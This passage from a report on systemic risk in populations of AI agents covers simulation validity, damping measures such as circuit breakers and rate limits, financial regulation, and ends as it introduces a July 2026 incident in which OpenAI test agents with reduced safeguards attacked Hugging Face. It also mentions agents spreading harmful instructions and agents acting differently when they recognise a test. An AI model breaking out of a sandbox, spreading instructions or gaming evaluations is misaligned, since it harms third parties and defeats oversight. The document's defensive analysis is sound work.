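Even the real model may change over time. In Wu and Xiao's tests, agents with no information about a partner gave away money about 60% of the time at first and 93% of the time within days, under the same model name. The direction of most effects was more stable than their size.

### Results that the design produces

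Some published simulations find herding or polarisation because their prompts more or less instruct the agents to behave that way. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations from 350 papers against six principles for studies that use language models to imitate human society. Its percentages exclude simulations that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
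| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not to invented statistics | 93% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 84% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36% |

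Only 14 simulations met all six. The figure for minimal control is uncertain because six language models judged the prompts and agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

The researchers also reran five experiments under stricter conditions. In one, on fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. In a herding experiment, the original prompt gave a single agent invented counts of how many others had chosen each answer. When the agent had to infer opinions from a group discussion instead, herding shrank, and in some configurations it vanished. The invented counts had made the odds of changing an answer about 1.5 times as high, roughly equivalent to raising the probability from 30% to 40%. An experiment on how social networks grow gave much the same result as before.

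*The PIMMUR Principles* doesn't apply its rules to studies of machine populations for their own sake, and a stress test of purchasing agents is one. Some of the rules would harm such a test. If the company will use 2,000 identical agents, giving them different personalities in the test could hide the errors they share. If the agents will see counts of other agents' choices once deployed, they should see counts in the test.

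Minimal control still matters because a prompt written specially for the test can create or conceal a failure. Unawareness still matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would at work. Small changes in a prompt's format can also affect behaviour. Population size had no detectable effect on Wu and Xiao's agents when the prompt gave only the number of complaints about a partner, but it did when the prompt also gave the percentage.

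### Checking a simulation against real data

Yang and colleagues collected 198 rumours from Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and gave their agents those users' profiles, contacts and earlier posts. They could then compare how each rumour spread in the simulation with how it had spread on Twitter. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes other checks, such as comparing agents' answers with large surveys of public attitudes.

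A simulated population needs to match how much real people's behavior varies, as well as its average. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared averages with human data, while fewer compared variation. Those that did usually found language models less varied than people. For example, real buyers might start hoarding at different points, spread evenly between a 10% and a 50% fall in stock, while simulated buyers all start at 30%. The averages match, but after a 20% fall, a quarter of the real buyers would be hoarding and none of the simulated ones would.

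Unlike social scientists simulating people, testers of AI agents can put the actual agents into the simulation. They still need to check how accurately it represents everything around the agents, including suppliers, customers and other companies' software. One way is to recreate a past incident and see whether the simulation produces a similar outcome. Famous incidents are poor tests because the models' training data probably included accounts of them.

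### Deploying in stages

A simulation contains only what its builders put in. The two-week live test in *Agents of Chaos* used real email accounts and chat channels, which a simplified environment might have left out, and it exposed security breaches. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages that gradually expose more of an organisation to possible harm, combined with simulations, records of real use, comparison with baselines, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) applies red teaming to agents that interact at scale.

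The company might start with 100 purchasing agents and double the number at each stage. If the loop gain starts at 0.1 and grows in proportion to the number of agents, it will be 0.8 with 800 agents. The population is still stable at that point, although it multiplies a disturbance by five. The next doubling takes the gain to 1.6, and the first small shortage sets off panic buying. Passing one stage is therefore little evidence that the next will be safe, unless someone measures the gain. An operator who plotted it after each stage would see that it was going to reach 1 at about 1,000 agents and could stop well before that.

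A quiet stage can also mislead, because agents that behave well for a month without a shortage haven't shown how they react to one. The operator may have to create a small shortage on purpose. Reid and colleagues limit their advice to organisations that control all the agents involved. When several companies release agents into the same market, each company's stages may be small while the total number of agents grows quickly, and no single company can see all of them.

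The operator also needs to be able to undo a stage. Restoring an earlier version of the model won't remove a harmful instruction that agents have saved in their own files, so the operator should copy those files too before each stage begins.

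## Ways to damp interactions between agents

When a population's loop gain nears 1, its operator can stop adding agents or weaken their effects on one another. Damping is any measure that shrinks a disturbance as it passes through a population. Engineers and stock exchanges have used many such measures for decades, but researchers have tested only a few on AI agents.

### Weaker or faster corrections

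An agent that corrects a problem strongly but late can cause the swings it was supposed to prevent. Suppose a purchasing agent tries to keep a warehouse's stock at a target level, and let x be the distance from that target. If k is the strength of the correction and d is the age of the agent's information in steps, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t − d)

With no delay, each step multiplies the gap x by 1 − k, so the gap closes for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1.2, a gap of 100 becomes −20, then 4, then −0.8.

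With a delay of one step, if x is multiplied by λ each step, λ must satisfy λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, both values of λ are complex with magnitude √k, so x swings back and forth and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each step. The swings die out only if k is below 1. At k = 1.2, the same gap of 100 becomes 100, 100, −20, −140, −116, 52, 191, and the swings keep growing. Longer delays lower the limit further.

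| Delay in steps | k must stay below |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

When several agents correct the same shortfall, their corrections add up. One agent that orders a quarter of a warehouse's shortfall each step, using information one step old, eliminates the shortfall without overshooting. Five such agents that don't know about each other together order 1.25 times the shortfall each step, and the stock level swings more and more widely.

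The agents could order less each time or get fresher data. They could also subtract the orders already on their way, but they would need a shared record because none of them can see the others' orders. Ordering less also closes the gap more slowly. If each step corrects 5% of the remaining gap (k = 0.05), 60% of the original gap remains after ten steps even with no delay, which may be too slow if the shortage is real.

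### Limits on how fast agents act

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given period. Language model providers already limit how many requests a customer can send. If three agents each answer every message from the other two, the number of messages keeps growing, but a limit of ten an hour per agent holds the total at 30 an hour. The agents will probably stay at 30 an hour until somebody intervenes, because they still try to answer every message. Tolls leave more room for urgent requests, if the operator can work out the right price.

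Programs that retry failed requests need a different kind of limit. With exponential backoff, a program doubles its wait after each failure. This reduces the load on an overloaded server, but if all the programs failed at the same moment, they also retry at the same moment, as AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) points out. Adding jitter, a random variation in the wait, spreads the retries out. Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015) popularised this method among cloud engineers.

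Suppose 1,000 clients fail together, and the server can answer 100 requests a second and refuses the rest. With backoff alone, they all return after 1 second and 100 get an answer. The other 900 return 2 seconds later, then 800 after another 4, and so on. The last 100 get an answer on the tenth attempt, 1,023 seconds (about 17 minutes) after the original failure. By then the server has received 5,500 requests and has been idle for nearly all of the time.

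With jitter, each client waits a random time between zero and the current backoff limit. Once the limit reaches 16 seconds, even if all 1,000 clients were still retrying, they would send only about 63 requests a second. Nearly all clients get an answer within half a minute.

Backoff and jitter spread retries out but don't reduce their number, so AWS also recommends limiting how many are allowed. A limit on retries as a share of all requests can stop a storm that a limit per request may not. In the retry-storm example, the server received 30 new requests per step and could answer 35. Allowing one retry per request could still double the load to 60, but if clients may retry only 10% of their requests in total, the load can't exceed 33 and the storm can't sustain itself.

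With load shedding, the server itself refuses work that it can't finish in time. In the same example, clients resend a request after four steps, so the server could refuse new requests whenever 140 are already waiting. Every request it accepts then gets an answer before the client tries again. But if the refused clients are agents that switch to another provider, load shedding at one provider can overload the next, unless the refusal includes an instruction to wait and the agents follow it.

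AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* notes that delays between retries may make users wait longer, and that a program should give up immediately when it detects that the fault isn't temporary.

### Halts

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. Before 3:25 p.m., share trading in the United States stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Single shares also have limits, described in the investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*. Nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the sale of Accenture shares for one cent during the Flash Crash.

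The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, reviews how the thresholds have changed over the years. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 4.5% halted trading for half an hour. Prices reached the next threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the 2010 Flash Crash, when the Dow Jones fell about 9%.

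The current thresholds halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. This is limited evidence that the halts helped, because the most volatile minutes of a day tend to be followed by calmer ones anyway, and there was no similar market without a halt for comparison. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, when prices were still adjusting to overnight news.

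*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study by the EU's markets regulator, examined trading halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments over nine months of 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. When the main exchange halted an instrument, trading also dried up on smaller exchanges that were still open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Halting one market can therefore partly halt others unintentionally.

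The chief worry about circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their selling triggers the halt. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived this effect from a model of investors who dislike being unable to trade. They then found the predicted pattern in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose faster and faster, trading increased, and further falls became more likely. But a market close to the threshold has also fallen a long way that day, and big falls are usually volatile whether or not a halt is near.

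The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its better evidence is from 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% but got no closer to 7%. It also argues that 7% can't have been a special level because the index fell further after the halt on all four days, but that doesn't really test for a magnet effect, which is supposed to pull the index down before a halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, also reported favourable results for the March halts. According to Global Trading, that research found that traders held back just before them. The Working Group and the Federation both include the businesses that run the halts, so they aren't neutral.

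China's experiment with circuit breakers is the strongest case for the magnet effect. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% threshold and a full closure at 7%. On 4 January the market reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and closed at 1:33, less than seven minutes after reopening. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and closed at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. The regulator dropped the rule after four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that a spokesman said the rule hadn't been the main cause of the slump, but that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect".

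*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, compares those four days with the ten trading days before them. Near the threshold, the trend and ordinary volatility changed little, but sudden price jumps became more likely. In the earlier period, when the threshold wasn't yet in force, distance to it didn't predict jumps. This comparison addresses the problem in the E-mini data, but four days is a tiny sample and other research on the episode disagrees. Limits on single shares may work differently, since *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that they calmed trading.

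These results are consistent if a circuit breaker's effect depends on how often the market comes near its threshold. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, whereas the Chinese market reached its 5% threshold on two of the circuit breaker's first four days. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen similarly recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets. He also suggests looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt that depends on volatility, which in its model weakens the magnet effect.

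For AI agents, the length of the halt would have to suit the speed of their decisions. The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for high-frequency programs, but an agent that decides every three minutes might not be affected by it. A halt also helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as new buyers arriving or a person checking the news. Identical agents that read the same false headline may all still try to sell 15 minutes later. The closest thing to a test with language models is the simulated bank run in which depositors formed a coalition and had to give notice before withdrawing. The bank failed much less often, but the coalition may have helped as much as the notice.

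### Batch auctions

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price that balances supply and demand.

Suppose news makes a share worth $20.10 while somebody's offer to sell at $20.00 is still standing. In continuous trading, the first firm to accept the offer makes ten cents a share, so firms spend heavily on being slightly faster. In a batch auction held every tenth of a second, all the firms that react before the auction compete on price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals gains only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens one time in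 1,000.

Holding an auction every tenth of a second would probably prevent some sub-second crashes, because buyers would have time to respond before a large sell order used up every offer to buy. It is less useful against longer crashes. The steep part of the Flash Crash lasted about four minutes, long enough for 2,400 auctions, and traders who sell because the price has fallen could do so in each one.

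There are also practical objections. An exchange that switches alone may lose customers to those that still trade continuously. A firm that buys in one market and sells in another has to wait for the auction to learn whether it got the first half of the trade, and it carries the risk until then. A delay of a tenth of a second also makes no difference to agents that take minutes to decide. An exchange could hold an auction every ten minutes for them, but that would delay everybody's corrections, with the consequences in the table above.

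### Independent judgement

The simplest safeguard against herding is to have every agent commit to an answer privately before any of them sees the others' answers. In the product-test example, this made a large group far more accurate. It doesn't help with errors that copies of one model share, and it is hard to arrange in a market, where the price reveals what others have done.

Secrecy also prevents agents from correcting each other. Developers could let agents see each other's answers and instruct them to stand firm, but Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found that such instructions also hinder correction. They had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after reading that several peers unanimously gave a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their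 correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts.

They then tried six countermeasures and measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted a right answer when it had been wrong. The table shows how three of the countermeasures changed these rates on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Countermeasure | Keeps its own right answer | Accepts a right answer from peers |
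| --- | --- | --- |
| "Reflection" prompt | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Prompt to change only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first, subjects where it can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning first, subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The reflection prompt comes from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which tested it only as a way to reduce conformity. By these figures, it improves accuracy only if cases where an agent is right and its peers are wrong are at least about twice as common as cases where the agent is wrong and its peers are right. If the peers' answer is as reliable as the agent's own, the two cases are equally common and the prompt lowers accuracy.

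Hussain and Nielbo attribute the pattern to the evidence available to the model. It can't tell right peers from wrong ones, so a prompt can only make it trust all of them less. Working through the problem gives it separate evidence, if the problem allows that. They divided the subjects into the two kinds after seeing a similar pattern in their data, which would normally make the division suspect, but a person who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The peers were scripted and each model replied only once, so the experiment can't show how a live group would develop.

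Appointing a contrarian may not reduce conformity. One peer with the right answer in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%, but a devil's advocate who offered a second wrong answer had no clear effect. Concealing who is judging the agents might help, since five of the six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) conformed more under evaluation.

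### Containment

An operator who can't prevent a failure can still limit its size. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a program that cut off all trading at a loss of $20 million would have acted after roughly two minutes, even if nobody understood the fault. The program would have to run separately from the trading software. A spending cap on each agent is much weaker than a cap on the whole group, because 2,000 agents with $5,000 each can still spend $10 million in a morning. But agents that know about a shared cap may hurry to spend before it runs out, another example of the magnet effect.

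Separating agents into groups works well against contagion. Suppose an instruction infects all 100 agents in a group, and each has a 0.5% chance of passing it to another group. Each infected group then infects an average of 0.5 others, so the outbreak eventually ends. At 2%, each infects an average of two others, and the outbreak can keep spreading. The coding-team experiment with mind viruses also suggests that separation limits contagion.

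Separating agents into groups is less effective in markets. In the invented market, 400 agents have a loop gain of 2. If the agents and the ordinary buyers are both divided evenly among four markets, the gain in each is still 2, because each sale moves the price four times as far. The gain would fall to 0.5 if each market had as many ordinary buyers as the original.

Switching off every agent at once is sometimes necessary, but it can cause a new disturbance. If the agents include most of a market's buyers, prices will fall when they leave. If they all restart together, they may overwhelm whatever they depend on, as the AWS servers did when they all tried to renew their leases. A staged shutdown first blocks new tasks and irreversible actions, then stops the agents group by group, and later restarts them group by group with random delays. A staged shutdown is too slow to contain an instruction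 that spreads between agents within minutes. Agents infected by such an instruction also need their files cleaned before they restart.

### Which tool for which mechanism

| Tool | What it damps | How it fails | Status with language-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker or faster correction | Swings caused by delay | Several agents correct the same gap | Proposed |
| Rate limits, backoff with jitter, load shedding | Retry storms and endless replies | Agents stay at the limit or move the load elsewhere | In use for requests to models and cloud services, little tested against cascades |
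| Tolls | Overuse of shared resources | The operator misjudges the price | Mostly theory |
| Circuit breakers | Selling that feeds on falling prices | Agents rush to act before the halt | Proposed, with one related test in a simulated bank run |
| Batch auctions | Races for speed | Slower loops carry on from one auction to the next | Proposed |
| Private answers, reasoning first | Herding | Private answers block good corrections, and reasoning helps only where agents can check the answer | Reasoning first tested with scripted peers |
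| Different models | Shared errors | The models have the same blind spots | Tested on sets of questions |
| Warnings in prompts | Contagion of instructions | A differently worded instruction gets through | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Separated groups | Contagion | Too many links remain between groups | Tested with six agents |
| Spending caps, staged shutdown | The size of the loss, whatever the cause | Individual caps add up, and a shutdown in stages may be too slow | Proposed as a defence against cascades |

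## Regulating agent populations for systemic risk

A company can damp only the agents it controls. If five companies each put 50 agents into the invented market, each company's loop gain is a safe 0.25, but the combined gain of 1.25 makes the market unstable. None of the five has broken a rule or has the data to see the problem. Bank regulators have faced a similar difficulty for decades and address it with macroprudential policy, which aims at the stability of the whole system as well as the soundness of each firm.

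### When a safety rule makes everyone sell

Suppose a rule requires every bank to hold at least $8 of its own money for each $100 of assets, and ten banks each have $100 of assets and exactly $8 of their own money. If asset prices fall by 1%, each bank is left with $99 of assets and $7 of its own money. Under the rule, $7 can support only $87.50 of assets, so each bank has to sell $11.50 worth. Selling is prudent for one bank, but the ten banks together sell $115 worth. If every $100 of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by another 1.15%. This fall is larger than the first, so the loop gain is above 1 and the banks' compliance with the rule drives the crash.

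A macroprudential regulator would make the banks hold $10 of capital for every $100 of assets in good times and lower the requirement to $8 when losses arrive. After the same 1% fall, each bank has $9 for its $99 of assets, about 9%, so it meets the lower requirement without selling anything. Basel III, the international banking agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, includes a buffer of this kind, and the Bank of England cut its version to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

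In the UK, the main task of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). No comparable body oversees AI agents that buy parts, write software or manage electricity.

### What the instruments would measure

Buffers are the hardest macroprudential instrument to apply to agents, because an agent has no balance sheet. The companies behind agents do, so a regulator could make them hold insurance or a deposit. That would pay for some of the damage but wouldn't directly lower the loop gain. A closer equivalent to a buffer is keeping the gain low enough in calm conditions that it stays below 1 under stress. In the earlier crypto example, the gain quadrupled when buyers withdrew three quarters of their offers, so a market that has to survive such a withdrawal needs a calm-conditions gain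 below 0.25. An exchange could enforce this by limiting the agents' share of trading, because it sees every order. A similar limit would be hard to enforce on purchasing agents that order by email or on suppliers' websites, because nobody sees enough of their orders.

In a system-wide stress test, a regulator asks many firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical shock, adds up their responses, and then asks how they would react to the combined effect. The Bank of England did this in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. With AI agents, a regulator could connect the firms' agents to one simulated market and compare the outcome with a run in which each agent acts alone. The regulator could then observe what the agents do instead of relying on managers' guesses about what they would do, as in the banking version. But firms would have to give the regulator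 access to their agents, including instructions they may regard as trade secrets.

Regulators also place extra requirements on banks whose failure would spread to other banks. For agents, the relevant measure would be how many depend on a given model, tool or data source, which may have little to do with the supplier's size.

Exposure reporting would provide that figure. EU authorities already collect similar data on technology in finance. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. If firms also listed the models their agents use, a regulator could calculate the concentration index that Nagaraj and Lee suggest. Listing only direct suppliers isn't enough, because three banks may buy agents from three vendors that all rent the same model.

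### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches systemic risk to individual general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. To count as systemic, a risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it could harm health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, considering factors such as the number of businesses that use them.

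Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. This should help with faults that every copy of a model shares, since only the provider can correct them all. The Act's preamble mentions the risk of a chain reaction that affects a whole city.

However, training computation is a poor measure of how much of a population runs on a model. Suppose one model took 10²⁶ operations to train and runs 1% of the agents in a market, while another took 10²⁴ and runs 40%. The Act presumes systemic risk only for the first, although a fault in the second would do far more damage in that market. Providers also don't decide how many agents their customers run, what instructions those agents get or whom they contact. If the 200 agents in the invented market ran on models from ten providers, all ten could test their own models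 thoroughly and still not foresee the crash. The Act mainly requires tests of one model at a time, which can't reveal what Bisconti and colleagues call emergent systemic risk.

### Rules for trading programs

MiFID II, the EU's law on trading in financial instruments, has covered algorithmic trading since 2018. Its definition of algorithmic trading includes any program that decides the details of orders with little or no human involvement, so it would include a language model that trades for an investment firm. The firm must test its algorithms, limit the orders they can send, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and must give firms an environment for testing their algorithms.

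These rules address interaction more than the AI Act does, because they require a firm to check that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading. But they don't require firms to test their algorithms against one another's, so an agent from the invented market could easily pass when tested alone.

Firms must also name the algorithm behind each trade in their reports to regulators. This is already a working system of agent identifiers, but each firm chooses its own labels. Two firms that use the same vendor's model therefore report two different algorithms, and a regulator who counted labels would overestimate the variety in the market. Most of the duties fall on investment firms, and a private person who lets an agent trade through a brokerage account usually isn't one. A European population comparable to Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would therefore come under these rules mainly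 through its brokers.

### Critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime let financial regulators oversee companies that supply many financial firms. The table's EU count comes from CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, and its UK list comes from Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

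| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg |
| Specialist AI companies | None | None |

AI companies will probably join the EU list. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters they were likely to meet the criteria but gave no date, CNA reports. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

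Both regimes mainly protect against outages and cyberattacks. Outages are a problem in finance. CNA mentions a Google Cloud failure in October 2026 that affected several European firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft failure in November. But a model could stay online the whole time and still give 10,000 trading agents the same bad advice. BlackRock's designation comes closest to this problem because it covers Aladdin, a platform that many institutions use to manage investments. Even there, The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes the aim as reducing the risk of widespread disruption, which is different from checking whether Aladdin's users all act alike.

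Jurisdiction is another difficulty. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the Dora list includes some EU subsidiaries. Populations of agents are even harder to assign to a jurisdiction. An agent's owner might live in Portugal, rent an American model and buy from a supplier in Vietnam. The bank, exchange or marketplace that the agent uses has a location and often a licence, so it is probably the most practical place to enforce a rule.

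### What financial authorities have said

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers among the vulnerabilities associated with AI in 2024. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor them. Its June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed 12 practices for financial firms, which it has since finalised. The practices cover governance, the management of AI systems over their lifetime, cyber risk and suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. These areas mostly concern how a firm manages its own systems, so a firm could follow all 12 practices and still run agents that sell whenever other firms' agents do. The Board's decisions also aren't binding.

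Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could increase rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In June she told a central bankers' conference, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She also doubted that a person could realistically check every action. However, her most immediate worry about AI was cyberattacks, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*.

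By November the FPC was warning that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports this along with an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so the 2% could account for a tiny or a large share of transactions.

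No authority appears to have completed a system-wide exercise with AI agents by early December 2026. The Treasury Committee had recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests and adding such scenarios to cyber and operational tests. In October the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The closest equivalent is Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub had AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. The project can show when such agents herd, but a system-wide exercise would need the agents that firms actually use.

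Breeden also suggested using this kind of simulation to explore how to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. A uniform goal is dangerous because it makes agents more alike. If every agent had to stop trading when volatility reached twice its normal level, they would all withdraw their offers to buy at the same moment, much like the ten banks selling together. A regulator could instead make firms choose different limits. If the limits were spread evenly between 1.5 and 3.5 times normal volatility, a doubling would stop only a quarter of the agents. A single compulsory test poses a subtler version of this problem, because the models' errors may become more correlated if developers all train their models to pass it.

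### Acting before there is any harm

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote in September 2026 that a more formal framework might emerge in time but that "regulation is not, in my view, the right place to start". He wants understanding, testing and credible points of intervention first, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The evidence so far gives him some support, because the dangerous feedback between language-model traders has appeared in simulations and the FPC considers their use in systemically important functions limited. Strict limits now would certainly impose costs, and the size of the harm they would prevent is unknown.

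The argument for starting early is that regulation takes time. Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023, its rules came into force in January 2025, and the first designations followed in July 2026. Three months before those designations, the Treasury Committee complained that the powers were unused (Bruce, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). HM Treasury (2024) expected each new case to take about six months from recommendation to decision. If the number of agents on one model doubled every three months, it would quadruple in that time.

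Collecting information first would partly address both arguments. Exposure reports cost far less than limits on trading, and without them nobody can tell whether limits are necessary.

### Identifiers and registries

Several proposals would also provide such information outside finance. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, adds ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. Banks already need some of this. According to Business Quarter, they will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

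A registry would list each agent's identifier with its owner, underlying model and permissions. It could therefore show how many agents there are, which someone testing the invented market would need to know to predict the crash. Account counts are a bad substitute because they can be inflated, as Moltbook's were.

Registration works only if somebody turns unregistered agents away, and banks, exchanges and marketplaces again seem well placed to do this. It also creates security and privacy risks. Attackers could use a public list of agents and their permissions to find the ones that can move money, while whoever kept a private list would have a detailed record of people's business.

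### Incident reports

Most reporting duties apply only once a serious incident has occurred, which is too late for some failures that arise across a population of agents. Suppose 50 companies' purchasing agents each order 10% more than usual in the same week, and their suppliers have only 5% spare capacity. No company has an incident to report, but the combined orders will cause a shortage. A regulator would need to collect routine order totals to predict it.

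Reports of small outbreaks would be useful too, because the average size of outbreaks helps to estimate an instruction's reproduction number. If that number is 0.8, a rule requiring companies to report only outbreaks of 100 or more agents would exclude nearly all the data, and the reported cases would make the instruction look far more infectious than it is. Companies have little reason to disclose small failures, so the reports would probably need to be confidential, and perhaps companies would need protection from penalties.

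### Markets built for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that people deliberately design the markets in which agents trade. They classify agent economies by whether they arise by accident or by design, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to a vast, accidental and highly permeable agent economy.

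In a controlled market, the operator could require identifiers, measure the loop gain directly and halt trading. It could also limit how much agents can move between their market and ordinary ones. With a limit of $10 million a day, a crash inside couldn't force more than $10 million of sales outside that day. A limit of zero would make the market useless to an agent that needs to buy real parts, but each increase lets a crash force more sales outside.

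Companies would also have to choose the controlled market over ordinary ones, where their agents can trade freely. Few would do so unless a rule required it or ordinary markets turned their agents away. The FPC noted that some financial institutions now restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. Those restrictions protect each institution's own customers, but the agents may gather at the institutions that still let them in.

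## How much these dynamics add to catastrophic risk from AI

A single AI system might cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching somebody to make a biological weapon. Interaction adds to the risk only if connected agents do more damage than the same agents separately. In the largest real case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

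### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It intended to keep the agents apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was responsible for most of what followed.

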